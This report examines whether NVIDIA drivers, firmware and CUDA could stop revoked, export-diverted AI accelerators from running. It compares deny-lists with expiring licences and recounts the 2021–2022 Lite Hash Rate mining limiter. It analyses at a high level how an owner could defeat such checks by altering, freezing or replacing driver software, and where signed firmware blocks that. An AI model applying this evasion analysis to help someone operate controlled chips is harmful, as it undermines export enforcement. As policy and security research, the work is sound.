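# Can GPU drivers, firmware and CUDA refuse to run revoked AI accelerators?

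## How GPU software starts a chip, and where it could refuse

An AI accelerator is a chip built or used for the arithmetic of machine learning. Most accelerators in data centres are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company NVIDIA designs most of those. The United States restricts who may receive the most capable accelerators, but O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point to evidence of large-scale diversion to countries under export controls. A diverted accelerator, meaning one that has reached a user or country its export terms did not allow, works as well as any other. An authority can revoke an accelerator by declaring its recorded identity no longer valid for use, but this only changes an entry in a register. Stopping the chip requires a refusal check, which is code that looks up the chip's status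 and, if it has been revoked, prevents it from starting or running work.

NVIDIA's own software is the obvious place for a refusal check, because all of it has to work before a GPU can do anything useful. That software includes a driver on the host computer, firmware that runs on processors inside the GPU, and CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform for general computation on its GPUs.

Suppose an exporter reports that a server with eight H100s, data-centre GPUs of NVIDIA's Hopper generation, never reached its declared buyer, and the authority revokes the eight GPUs' identities. A few weeks later, a company in a country where the chips were not supposed to go switches the server on. The company has the administrator's password and physical access to the server, and can leave the network cable unplugged.

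### From the power button to the first computation

The GPU starts before the operating system loads anything for it. NVIDIA's start-up code is stored on each card in a memory chip called the firmware ROM. NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 NVL card (2024) describes a security controller that authenticates the contents of this ROM before it lets the GPU boot from them. The GPU also contains a Foundation Security Processor (FSP). According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the FSP runs from unchangeable code in the chip, starts as soon as power arrives and finishes its own secure boot before any driver loads. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the H100's security design from patents, forum posts and their own experiments. They report that the FSP's boot code checks the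 FSP's firmware, as does the external controller on boards that have one.

These checks rely on code signing. The manufacturer computes a short fingerprint of the code and combines it with a secret key to produce a signature, which travels with the code. The matching public key can verify a signature but cannot create one. If someone changes a single bit of the code, the fingerprint no longer matches the signature and the chip will not run it. Signed firmware is firmware that the chip accepts only with the manufacturer's valid signature. A valid signature guarantees that the code came from the manufacturer, but not that it is recent or contains a refusal check.

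If the start-up code refused to continue at this point, the card would appear dead, because the operating system would find a device that never becomes ready. This stage also has the strongest evidence of a chip's identity. NVIDIA (2023) lists several places to read a serial number, from a sticker on the card to the server's management controller, but anyone can copy that number. NVIDIA also burns a unique secret key into fuses in each chip during manufacture, as Gu and colleagues describe, which lets the chip prove its identity. Someone sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a key that traces back to the one in the fuses, and a certificate from NVIDIA confirms that the signature came from that chip. Attestation builds on this with a signed report from the chip about its identity and the software it runs.

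The start-up code can get revocation information only from memory on the board or through the server, which the owner controls. The chip already reads some stored settings at this stage. The Linux kernel documentation describes configuration "knobs", such as those for error correction and confidential computing, whose lasting values are stored in a memory called the InfoROM and take effect at the next start. A "revoked" setting could in principle be stored there too, though the documentation mentions none, and something would still have to write it.

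Next the operating system loads NVIDIA's kernel module, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system's core and communicates with the GPU. NVIDIA's Linux driver documentation describes two versions, one with published source code and one without. NVIDIA supports GPUs from Blackwell (the generation after Hopper) onward only with the published version. No chip verifies this module. The operating system may require a signature on it, but the owner decides which signatures it accepts, and NVIDIA explains how to compile the published version from source.

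The kernel module can tell one chip from another. NVIDIA documents that nvidia-smi, the command-line tool for its driver, lets a user select a GPU by its board serial number or its UUID, a long number meant to be unique to the chip. In the forum thread *Nvidia-smi not present in Jetson Linux*, a user quotes the tool's help text, which includes an option that lists "blacklisted" GPUs with their UUIDs. This is a small precedent for excluding chips by identity. An authority's revocation list would need the same sort of lookup, plus a way to stop the owner from emptying the list. If the module refused to start a chip, it would write an error to the system log and skip the device. Our owner would see no GPUs if the authority had revoked them all, or seven if it had revoked only one.

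Then the module hands the GPU its main firmware. Since the Turing generation of 2018, NVIDIA's GPUs have contained a GPU System Processor (GSP), which runs as firmware much of what used to be driver code on the host. The files come with the driver and sit on the host's disk, according to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*, each serving a whole architecture or several. On Hopper and Blackwell the handover goes as follows:

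1. The module waits until the security processor inside the GPU has finished its own start-up.
2. The module sends it a message with the memory address of a first piece of firmware, along with a fingerprint, a public key and a signature.
3. The security processor verifies the signature and starts that first piece, which in turn authenticates and launches the main GSP firmware.

The owner's computer loads the code from the owner's disk, but the chip controls whether it runs. This makes the GSP the most interesting place for a refusal check. NVIDIA could add one in an ordinary driver release, and the owner could not remove it without breaking the signature. The check would run inside the chip it has to identify, close to the fused key. It is unclear which internal processor may use that key, because NVIDIA's patents conflict with one of its presentations, as Gu and colleagues note. To refuse,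 the GSP could return an error to the module instead of reporting success, or start normally and then not set up anything a computation needs. However, NVIDIA documents a setting that makes the driver run without GSP firmware, so the check would work only on chips and drivers that require that firmware.

Older chips reach much the same arrangement in more steps. On Ampere, the generation before Hopper, signed start-up code from the card's ROM runs before the driver loads, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*. A signed loader must then start the GSP.

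Once the firmware is running, a program can open the device through the user-space driver, the set of driver libraries that applications load. The most important of these here is NVIDIA's closed-source libcuda. NVIDIA supplies it as compiled machine code, identical for both versions of the kernel module, and the chip does not verify it. The library can query the chip's UUID, and if it refused to run the chip, the user would see the familiar error that the machine has no usable CUDA device.

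Gu and colleagues intercepted the traffic between this library and the kernel module on an H100 in confidential mode. They found that the two interact mainly when a program initialises CUDA, sets up channels to the GPU or cleans up memory. The library launches computations largely by itself. A refusal check in the kernel module would therefore naturally run when a program starts. It would need its own timer or help from the GSP to stop a training run already under way.

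The last piece of software is the framework, such as PyTorch, which turns a researcher's code into work for the GPU. Other organisations write these frameworks, mostly as open source. A framework could get the GPU's UUID from libcuda and raise an error if the UUID was on a list of revoked chips, but the owner would delete that check from the code.

Every software layer on the host gets its information about the chip from the layer beneath it. If the owner changes the kernel module to report a false serial number, libcuda and the framework receive the false number. Only a signature from the chip itself would reveal that the number is false, and only to someone who requests the signature and can act on the result.

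### Deny-lists and expiring licences

Wherever the refusal check runs, it needs a way to detect that the authority has revoked these eight chips. The two ways of doing this behave very differently when no message arrives.

A deny-list is a list of revoked identities, and any chip not on it runs. The list is small enough to ship inside a driver release, since a UUID takes 16 bytes and 100,000 revoked chips would fill 1.6 megabytes. The obstacle is timing, because a release from March can't include a chip that the authority revokes in April. If the owner of the eight H100s stays on the March release, the check finds no match and lets the chips start. Engineers call this failing open, which means that the system permits an action when information is missing.

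An expiring licence is a signed permission for one chip that runs out unless it is renewed. The authority revokes it by not renewing it, which doesn't require contact with the chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) gives an example licence for 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. That is about six and a half days of continuous running at the H100 NVL's top listed speed of 1,785 million cycles a second, and nearly eleven days at its base speed. A server that disappeared with a fresh licence would stop within about that time, even if it were disconnected from the network. This is called failing closed, which means that the system forbids use when information is missing.

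| | Deny-list | Expiring licence |
|---|---|---|
| How the authority revokes | Adds the identity and gets the new list to the chip | Stops issuing licences for that chip |
| What happens if the owner goes offline | The chip keeps running | The chip stops when the licence runs out |
| Who bears the burden | The authority, which must reach the diverted chip | Every lawful owner, who must keep renewing |
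| What a mistake or outage does | Revoked chips run | Lawful chips stop |

A licence is much more secure than a deny-list, but it makes every lawful data centre depend on a licence issuer that must keep responding for as long as the chips are in use. Petrie suggests that even a lawful owner whose chips have no network connection could email the chips' identities to the regulator and load the licences by hand. But a chip refuses to run without a licence only once it has firmware that demands one. The eight H100s left the factory without such firmware, and until somebody installs it they will run with neither a licence nor a deny-list.

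A lookup over the network does not avoid this choice, because the check must either let the chip run or stop it when no answer comes. If it lets the chip run, unplugging the network cable defeats the check. If it stops the chip, each "still valid" answer works as a very short licence. NVIDIA already operates a lookup service. As Gu and colleagues describe, when a customer verifies a GPU in confidential mode, the verifying program checks with this service whether any certificate in the chip's chain has been revoked. If verification succeeds, the customer can switch the GPU to a state called READY and use it. This check is meant to protect the customer, though, and runs in the customer's own virtual machine.

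### Three ways round a refusal

Refusal is hard to enforce because the person it is meant to stop controls the host computer and may keep it offline. O'Gara and colleagues observe that past work on chip security largely aimed to protect users' privacy and secrets, whereas enforcement has to treat the users themselves as possible attackers. For example, in the threat model that Gu and colleagues describe for NVIDIA's confidential computing, a hostile host tries to read or alter a tenant's data. Attacks that only block service are excluded, because a host can always cut off its tenants. But an owner can defeat revocation just by keeping the revocation message from reaching the chip.

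The owner can do this by changing the software, by keeping an old version or by replacing it with something else.

Changing the software means removing the check, or the answer it relies on, from NVIDIA's code, which produces a modified driver (one changed by somebody other than the vendor). How hard this is depends on who can alter each layer and still have it run. Published source code is easy to alter, and closed machine code is laborious to alter. If the chip enforces a signature, altered code should be unable to run unless the signing key leaks or the checking code has a flaw. NVIDIA has put limits into this stack before, notably the 2021 Lite Hash Rate limiter on cryptocurrency mining, so there is a record of how such limits fared.

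An owner can avoid the refusal check without any technical skill by staying on a release from before the check existed, a frozen version, and never updating. The technical countermeasure is rollback protection, which uses a counter in the chip that only goes up and makes the chip reject firmware older than a set version. If the counter stands at 12 and release 13 introduces the check, release 12 will no longer start once the counter moves to 13, even though its signature is still valid. But moving the counter on a chip already in the field takes an update. Petrie describes the same weakness for security flaws, where a single faulty release can stay usable indefinitely on chips last updated before the fix. Whether the owner of the eight H100s ever leaves the old release depends on whether they need a newer one, for example to run a new model or fix a bug.

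Replacing the software means running the chip with a driver or library that does not contain NVIDIA's check. This is plausible because Linux developers are writing an open driver for NVIDIA GPUs called Nova, and Hubbard's 2026 patch to the kernel's *gpu* code lets it start Hopper and Blackwell chips. That start-up path still uses the chip's own security processor and NVIDIA's signed firmware. Courbot's 2025 patch to the *gpu* code also describes a signed loader as essential to starting the GSP on the older Turing and Ampere chips. A replacement driver would therefore remove a check in the kernel module but not one in the GSP firmware.

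The table sets each layer against the three, going only by how the software is built.

| Where the refusal check sits | Change the software | Keep an old version | Replace the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up firmware in the card's ROM | Needs NVIDIA's signature or a flaw in the check | Works until an update raises the counter | Needs NVIDIA's signature |
| GSP firmware | Needs NVIDIA's signature or a flaw in the check | Works if the chip still accepts the old file | Needs NVIDIA's signature |
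| Kernel module | Easy where the source is public | Works if the chip accepts the matching old firmware | Possible with another driver, which still loads signed firmware |
| User-space driver (libcuda) | Possible but laborious, as the code is closed | Works with the matching old module | Possible in principle, at the cost of rewriting the library |
| Framework | Easy, as the source is public | Works | Easy |

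The software components in the table depend on one another. NVIDIA tells people who compile the published kernel module to use the same version as the rest of the driver package. An owner who stays on a release that predates the revocation check therefore keeps a matching kernel module, GSP firmware and libcuda without it.

Whether NVIDIA could ever break up such a set on an H100 depends on whether rollback protection covers the GSP firmware, which its public documents leave open. The rollback protection in the NVIDIA product brief concerns the ROM on the card, while the GSP firmware is loaded from the host's disk at every start. NVIDIA also lists "firmware revocation" among the features it added with Turing and Ampere, without explaining there which firmware it covers. In its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, NVIDIA warns users of the Secure AI configuration that, from version 1.8.0 of the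 firmware for eight-GPU Hopper boards, going back to 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported". That could mean that the chip rejects the older version, or only that NVIDIA will not help anyone who installs it. If a counter does cover the GSP firmware, accepting one update would be enough to block every earlier release, but an owner with something to hide has good reason never to accept it.

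## What the published software shows about who can change it

To remove a refusal check, an owner has to find it, alter it and still get the chip to run. Published source code and technical documentation show fairly well how hard that would be at each layer of NVIDIA's software. NVIDIA has published the source code of a Linux kernel module for its GPUs since 2022, but the firmware below that module and the CUDA libraries above it remain closed source.

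### From a closed module to an open default

NVIDIA's older Linux module is mostly compiled code. According to the technical blog threedots.ovh, NVIDIA also obfuscated its symbols, so function names no longer reveal what the functions do. With release R515, in May 2022, NVIDIA added a second version with published source code. Its MIT and GPLv2 licences let anyone modify and redistribute the code. At the time, NVIDIA considered the open version ready for production only on Turing and Ampere data-centre GPUs. Owners of GeForce and workstation cards could enable it, but NVIDIA rated that support as alpha quality.

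The closed version stayed the default for about two more years. NVIDIA's documentation for release R525 said the open version still lacked power management and support for virtual GPUs. The R550 installer still chose the closed version. NVIDIA made the open version the default with R560 in 2024. In the forum thread *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary*, a company representative attributed the change largely to testing. Running every test on the closed modules, the closed modules with GSP firmware and the open modules was expensive, so NVIDIA wanted users on the version it tested most.

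In its documentation for the R595 release, NVIDIA still offers the closed version for Turing, Ampere, Ada and Hopper GPUs, so the company with the eight H100s could install either version.

If NVIDIA added a refusal check to the kernel module in its next release, anyone could find it by comparing the new source code with the old, because NVIDIA publishes the source with every release. A company with revoked accelerators would need one programmer to delete the check, or a copy of the module from someone who had already deleted it. NVIDIA's own instructions explain how to remove the old driver, install everything except the kernel modules from the new package, and then compile and install the modules. The altered module should work with the unaltered libcuda and firmware from the same release. Developers have already changed this module to restore direct transfers between consumer cards.

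NVIDIA has few ways to stop owners from removing the check from the open version of its driver. It could put the check only in the closed version, but the owner of an H100 could switch to the open one, and Blackwell GPUs run only the open one. It could also design future chips to accept only driver modules that NVIDIA compiled. That would undo a benefit NVIDIA claimed for the 2022 open-source release, that Linux distributors such as Canonical and SUSE could package and sign the driver themselves.

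NVIDIA documents that the open and closed versions of the module come from the same underlying source. The published code is therefore a partial guide to the closed module, and would help someone trying to find a check there. Hackaday, a website for electronics hobbyists, seems to have been wrong when it described the open module in 2022 as new code unrelated to the old driver.

### What stayed closed

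Publishing the module cost NVIDIA less control than it might seem, because much of the old driver had moved into the GSP firmware. threedots.ovh compared the files in an early R515 release:

| Component | Size |
|---|---|
| Main part of the closed kernel module | 44 MB |
| Main part of the open kernel module | 6.3 MB |
| GSP firmware | 39 MB |

PC Gamer's *Nvidia's moved most of the code to firmware* reported that Hector Martin, a developer of Linux for Apple computers, looked at the same release and counted almost 900 functions in the firmware. He put its size at 34 MB.

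These sizes are a poor measure of how much of the driver moved. The closed module also contains firmware for other processors in the GPU, and it supported older GPU generations that the open module doesn't. The GSP file is mostly data, with about 29 MB of data and just under 10 MB of executable code, according to the list of its contents on threedots.ovh. The code alone is still larger than the whole main part of the open module.

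The module on the host sends requests to the GSP, which initialises and manages the GPU. The closed module can also do this work itself on at least some chips, but the open module only has code for doing it through the GSP. If the GSP firmware refused to initialise a revoked Blackwell GPU, the owner could read and rewrite the whole open module but wouldn't find code there to initialise the GPU without the GSP.

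libcuda has stayed closed too. NVIDIA announced in 2022 that its user-space drivers would remain closed, and in the 2024 forum thread its representative knew of no plans to publish more of the stack. But since the chip doesn't verify libcuda, a check there would rely on secrecy alone. An owner who worked out which instructions perform the check could change them and keep the rest of the library.

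### Which firmware the chip verifies

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), says that at boot the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and that hardware prevents changes to the firmware after loading until the next reset. An answer in the forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller* gives the rough order of trust in an H100 as an external security controller (on boards that have one), the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GSP, and then a security processor called SEC2.

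On older chips, SEC2 runs earlier in the startup sequence and does more. *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, explains that an Ampere GPU's hardware directly verifies the most trusted code, called Heavy Secured, which can then verify and start less trusted code on other internal processors. The owner's computer loads a Heavy Secured program named Booter onto SEC2, the hardware checks Booter's signature, and Booter authenticates and starts the GSP firmware. The GSP file carries a separate signature for each family of chips, according to the list on threedots.ovh.

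On NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, the exchange between the driver and the FSP described in the previous section replaces Booter. In that exchange, the driver sends the chip the firmware's signature and the public key for checking it. If the chip accepted any key, owners could sign their own firmware and send their own key. The white paper's claim that only NVIDIA-signed firmware runs implies that the chip can recognise NVIDIA's key, but the Linux kernel documentation doesn't explain how. Documentation also can't establish how well this safeguard resists attack.

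A failure at this stage stops the whole driver. In the forum thread *VBIOS update on H100 (Intel TDX + H100)*, a user posted a log in which the FSP's boot commands failed, the driver reported that it could not boot, and the graphics part of the driver unloaded. This was a fault in the user's system, but a deliberate refusal by the same firmware should look similar, and editing the kernel module would not start the chip.

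### Whether the chip accepts old firmware

NVIDIA documents rollback protection, which it calls "ratcheting", for its automotive platform. At start-up, the platform compares each program's version with one stored in a fuse and blocks programs that are too old. This shows that NVIDIA knows how to build such protection, but not that its data-centre GPUs have it.

The Linux kernel source code provides evidence for Turing and Ampere GPUs. The Booter firmware file can contain several signatures for different versions. The open driver Nova reads a version number from fuses in the chip and picks the matching signature. For example, if the file supports versions up to 3, Nova continues when the fuses hold a 2, but stops and reports an invalid fuse version when they hold a 4. Deleting this test from Nova would probably not get Booter running, because the file would still lack a signature that suits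 the chip.

This looks like rollback protection for Booter, though the code doesn't label it that way. Even if it is, an up-to-date Booter might still accept an old GSP firmware file. The published code doesn't show whether Booter compares versions. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the signed start-up code in an Ampere card's ROM also lists versions for its signatures, but that code is also separate from the GSP firmware.

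The documents on Hopper and Blackwell give less detail. The Linux kernel documentation lists no version number in the driver's message to the FSP. The firmware could contain one, and the chip could compare it with a fuse, but neither NVIDIA nor the kernel developers document this. On the public evidence, rollback protection covers the firmware ROM of the H100 NVL and probably Booter on Turing and Ampere. Public documents don't establish whether it covers the GSP firmware in any generation.

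NVIDIA may be reluctant to block old GSP firmware widely because Linux developers have built open drivers around particular old releases. Nouveau, an open driver for NVIDIA GPUs, adopted the firmware from R535. The Linux 7.0.11 kernel source shows that the open driver Nova still requests version 570.144, while NVIDIA's own driver has reached R595. If an update raised a counter past 570.144, Nova would stop working on every supported chip that had taken the update. NVIDIA would be breaking its own work, since its engineers write much of Nova. Courbot, one of those engineers, plans to move Nova to newer firmware and drop 570.144, but Nova would then depend on the newer release.

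### Starting without GSP firmware

Owners of some GPUs can switch the GSP firmware off, so they may not need an old version to avoid a check in it. The driver then does the same work on the host, in code that the chip does not verify. This was still the normal arrangement in R550, when only "a few select products" used GSP firmware by default, according to NVIDIA. By release 575.64, the firmware was on by default for all GPUs from Turing onward, with a setting to turn it off, according to NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*. NVIDIA still documents such a setting for FreeBSD in release 595.80 (*Chapter 27. GSP Firmware*).

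NVIDIA doesn't list the chips on which the setting works. Its other documents narrow down which chips these could be, because the open module, unlike the closed one, can't run without the GSP.

| Generation | Kernel module | What verifies the GSP firmware | Can it start without GSP firmware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volta and older | Closed only | These chips have no GSP | Yes |
| Turing and Ampere | Open or closed | Booter, running on SEC2 | Yes, with the closed module |
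| Ada | Open or closed | Booter, running on SEC2 | Probably, with the closed module |
| Hopper | Open or closed, but only open on Grace Hopper | A first piece of firmware, which the FSP verifies | Not documented |
| Blackwell and later | Open only | The same on Blackwell | No, because the open module needs it |

This gap in the documentation matters for the eight H100s because, if the setting works on them, their owner could avoid a check in the GSP firmware without altering any code. The closed module supports Hopper, and the setting applies to the driver in general, so the H100s might start without GSP firmware. But the Linux kernel documentation describes only one way to start a Hopper GPU, and it ends with the GSP running. NVIDIA could remove the setting from later releases, but it would still work in the releases that have it.

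A chip still needs some signed firmware when the GSP is switched off. threedots.ovh describes another open NVIDIA driver, nvgpu, which the company uses mainly for its small Tegra chips. It doesn't need the GSP, and it supports some larger GPUs, including GA100, the chip in the A100 accelerator. But it still needs firmware for other processors in the GPU, and the set listed by threedots.ovh for one Tegra chip includes separate signature files for three of those processors. NVIDIA doesn't distribute a firmware set for the larger GPUs with this driver. A refusal check in one of these smaller programs, or in the start-up code on the card, could therefore still work with the GSP off.

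### Nouveau and the signature barrier

The history of Nouveau gives some idea of how well signed firmware holds up over years. Its developers, mostly from outside NVIDIA, wanted ordinary control of the hardware, including its clock speed. A GPU starts at a low speed, and the driver has to raise it before the card performs well. NVIDIA made clock control depend on signed firmware with an undocumented interface. The developers could still write driver code, but they couldn't sign firmware to replace NVIDIA's, and Hackaday reported in 2022 that the change had hurt the project with no remedy in sight.

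When NVIDIA published its kernel module in 2022, it noted that Nouveau could use the same GSP firmware as the official driver and so gain control of clocks and temperature. Nouveau added support for the firmware in Linux 6.7, and NVIDIA contributed 62 MB of firmware for three GPU generations to the public collection that Linux distributions draw on, according to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*. Nouveau could run without the firmware on the GeForce RTX 20 and 30 series, but users needed it to raise the clock speed. On the RTX 40 series, Nouveau required it.

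Nouveau's history is good evidence that capable programmers can spend years on a driver and still depend on the vendor's signature, but weaker evidence that nobody could break the signature check. Its developers were writing a driver for Linux distributions to ship, so an exploit or a leaked key would have been of little use to them. A company with many revoked H100s would have more money at stake and fewer scruples about using either, and its method would only have to work on its own machines.

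The episode also shows that NVIDIA can't recall copies of firmware it has put in a public collection. Anyone can keep the R535 files, which would not include any refusal check added in a later release. Unless a chip rejects old GSP firmware, each public release gives its owner another version to choose from.

### Replacing the CUDA library

A check in libcuda would be easier to avoid, because an owner can use the chip without libcuda. How practical that is depends on how much of the other software the owner would have to give up.

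NVIDIA's libcuda doesn't run on Nouveau's kernel module, as the NVIDIA representative confirmed in the 2024 thread, and neither does the nvidia-smi tool. An owner who switched to Nouveau would lose CUDA along with any check in it. Nova is meant to succeed Nouveau on newer chips, but its developers still considered it unstable in 2025. According to Courbot, its support for Hopper and Blackwell was not yet part of the kernel on 29 May 2026. For an owner who only wants to remove a check from the kernel module, editing NVIDIA's module is far less work, and libcuda still runs on it.

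NVK, which runs above the kernel, is an open driver for Vulkan, a standard for graphics and general computation. Some programs that run trained language models can use Vulkan. But most software for training models is written for CUDA and the NVIDIA libraries built on it, so an owner would have to rewrite much of that software or accept lower speed.

tinygrad, a small open-source machine-learning framework, takes a more direct route. It has its own code for sending work to NVIDIA GPUs without libcuda. This is feasible partly because the published kernel module shows how programs on the host communicate with it. The drawback is maintenance. threedots.ovh notes that NVIDIA guarantees no compatibility between its kernel module and user-space libraries from different releases, so a replacement library has to follow each change or stay with one release. An owner avoiding a refusal check might be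 happy to stay with one.

Translation layers such as ZLUDA also replace libcuda, but their main purpose is to carry out a program's CUDA calls on another maker's GPU. They would not make the eight H100s run, though they could make it easier for the owner to move to other accelerators.

All the replacements that use an NVIDIA GPU need something to start the chip first. NVK runs on an open kernel driver that loads NVIDIA's firmware. tinygrad can use NVIDIA's kernel module, which loads it too. A developer who also replaced that module would have to repeat its start-up sequence, and on Hopper and Blackwell the documented sequence includes the FSP's signature check. An owner with enough programmers could use these projects to bypass a check in libcuda. A check in the GSP firmware would stop all of them on chips that cannot start without that firmware, unless the owner found an older signed version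 that the chip still accepted.

### AMD's more open stack

AMD, NVIDIA's main rival in accelerators, publishes more of its software than NVIDIA does. Its kernel driver is part of Linux, and ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA, is largely open source. Hackaday noted in 2022 that the Linux drivers for AMD and Intel GPUs perform many functions in the kernel that NVIDIA leaves to its firmware.

AMD would therefore find it harder than Nvidia would to hide a refusal check on the host. An owner could delete the check from the source code of AMD's computing libraries as easily as from its kernel driver, whereas removing one from Nvidia's libcuda means editing machine code. AMD would also need the Linux maintainers to accept a check into the driver that comes with Linux, or else add it only to its own packages.

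AMD's GPUs do load closed firmware. Phoronix reported that the public Linux collection held 80 MB of AMD firmware, covering more than a decade of products up to the Instinct accelerators. NVIDIA's 62 MB of GSP firmware covered three generations. AMD's smaller amount per generation fits Hackaday's description, but it doesn't rule out a refusal check. Even a small piece of firmware can stop a chip that can't start without it. Such a check would need an enforced signature and rollback protection, as on an NVIDIA GPU.

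## The mining limiter of 2021 and 2022

NVIDIA has already tried to restrict chips against their owners' wishes. From February 2021 to October 2022, its software slowed many GeForce graphics cards, which it sells mainly for games, when their owners used them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. NVIDIA labelled most of these cards Lite Hash Rate (LHR), and people now use that name for the limiter too.

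LHR was milder than a refusal check because it slowed a card instead of stopping it. It also responded to what a card was computing, regardless of which card it was. But owners of LHR cards were in much the same position as the owner of the eight H100s. They had the cards in their own machines, chose which drivers to install, and could make money by getting round the limit.

Ethereum miners ran one calculation repeatedly with different inputs, and earned roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Each attempt produced a hash, so miners measured a card's speed in millions of hashes per second (MH/s). Mining programs display this number, so there are published speeds from before and after most of the workarounds.

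### How the limiter worked

NVIDIA announced the limiter on 18 February 2021, a week before its GeForce RTX 3060 card went on sale. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) said the driver would detect specific attributes of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the card's hash rate by around 50%. NVIDIA said it wanted the cards to reach gamers. It also launched a range of dedicated mining cards the same day, so it had a commercial reason to steer miners away from GeForce.

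Ethereum mining consists almost entirely of random memory accesses, and the card's memory bandwidth limits its speed (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*). This unusual workload made it fairly easy for the driver to distinguish mining from games and even from other computations.

An owner could have escaped such a limiter by installing a driver without it, so NVIDIA needed some control over which drivers worked with the card. Its spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo wrote that the limiter was "not just a driver thing". HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* quotes his description of a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the BIOS (the start-up firmware in the card's ROM). *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) describes the protection as signature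 checks on the BIOS and the driver.

NVIDIA gave few technical details, and it is unclear what the card checked, since NVIDIA's GPUs don't verify the kernel module. Windows checks driver signatures, but that check runs on the owner's computer. The card may have verified signed firmware packaged with the driver. Whatever the card checked, a valid signature did not guarantee that a driver contained the limiter.

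### NVIDIA's own unlimited driver

The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February 2021, and 18 days later, on 15 March, the Japanese site PC Watch reported a way round the limiter that seemed to need both a modified driver and a modified BIOS. The German site HardwareLuxx then tested different combinations of cards, drivers and BIOS files. It reached 35 MH/s with the modified BIOS and over 41 MH/s with the original, compared with its previous best of 21.7 MH/s on that card, according to bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021).

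NVIDIA itself had released the driver, version 470.05, the week before to developers and members of Microsoft's Windows testing programme, so nobody needed to modify anything. The company admitted that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development", which removed the limiter "in some configurations".

Other testers got similar results. Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* reports just under 22 MH/s with the previous driver, just under 42 MH/s with the new one, and 50.2 MH/s with the new driver and a higher memory speed. Notebookcheck's *NVIDIA attempts to close the stable door after the horse has bolted* gives a limited rate of 25 MH/s and an unlimited rate of 45 to 50 MH/s.

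Legit Reviews calculated that the card would make a profit of about $5.35 a day after electricity at 50 MH/s, paying back its $329 list price in 62 days. Halving the hash rate at the same electricity cost would cut the profit to about $2.50 a day and extend the payback time to a little over four months. Mining therefore remained profitable under the limiter, but miners had a reason to look for a way round it.

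Driver 470.05 lifted the limit only "in some configurations". According to Notebookcheck, the RTX 3060 had to be the computer's main graphics card and have a display connected. Otherwise the limiter started after a few minutes. In a computer with several cards, only the main one ran at full speed. Smith adds that the driver still checked the width of the card's connection to the computer, which is often narrow in mining rigs. The driver was also for Windows, while large mining operations preferred Linux. NVIDIA's mistake therefore mostly helped people who mined with a single card.

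NVIDIA took the driver off its website, but HotHardware and Notebookcheck quickly found other copies online. The driver had no expiry date, so the copies would keep working. In a reply under his article, Smith told a reader that every earlier RTX 3060 driver had included the limiter. NVIDIA had therefore controlled every available driver until it released this one.

### Revised cards and partial workarounds

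NVIDIA brought the limit back in driver 466.27, as Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* describes. An early RTX 3060 owner who had a copy of driver 470.05 had no reason to install 466.27.

NVIDIA responded more effectively by changing the cards. It began shipping a revised RTX 3060 in mid-May 2021 and, later that month, versions of the RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 with the limiter. According to Smith, the BIOS on these three later models required driver 466.71 or newer, which ruled out older drivers that lacked the limiter. Wccftech (2021) reported that the cards also had new chip identifiers.

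If NVIDIA wanted this rule to exclude driver 470.05, the cards can't simply have compared version numbers, because 470.05 was older than 466.71 but had a higher number. It belonged to a newer development branch. The new identifiers may have excluded it, since a driver normally works only with chips it was written to recognise. NVIDIA could give new identifiers to chips it hadn't yet sold, but not to the RTX 3060s already in people's computers.

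NVIDIA didn't try to limit cards it had already sold without a limiter. Wuebbling explained in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the reduced rate applied only to newly manufactured cards with the LHR label and "not to cards already purchased", so an RTX 3080 bought in 2020 kept its full speed. LHR is therefore evidence about restrictions built into a chip at the factory. NVIDIA never tested whether it could add a restriction later, as a refusal check on the eight H100s would have to do.

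The revised cards held up better than the first RTX 3060s, though miners soon recovered part of the lost speed. btarunr reports in *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* that the mining program NBMiner raised LHR cards from 50% of their full mining rate to between 68% and 70%. Private groups had already claimed to have their own programs for this. In August 2021, NiceHash, which makes mining software and runs a market for computing power, announced a workaround that reached 70%, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022).

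Miners could also get a card's full performance with the limit in place by mining Ethereum and another currency at the same time, as PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) describes. Some other currencies ran at full speed on their own, because the limiter targeted only Ethereum and a few closely related currencies.

### The theft of February 2022

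On 23 February 2022, NVIDIA discovered that intruders had entered its systems. NVIDIA's *Security Notice* (2022) confirms that they took employee passwords and some proprietary information and began leaking it online. A group called Lapsus$ claimed responsibility and said it had a terabyte of data.

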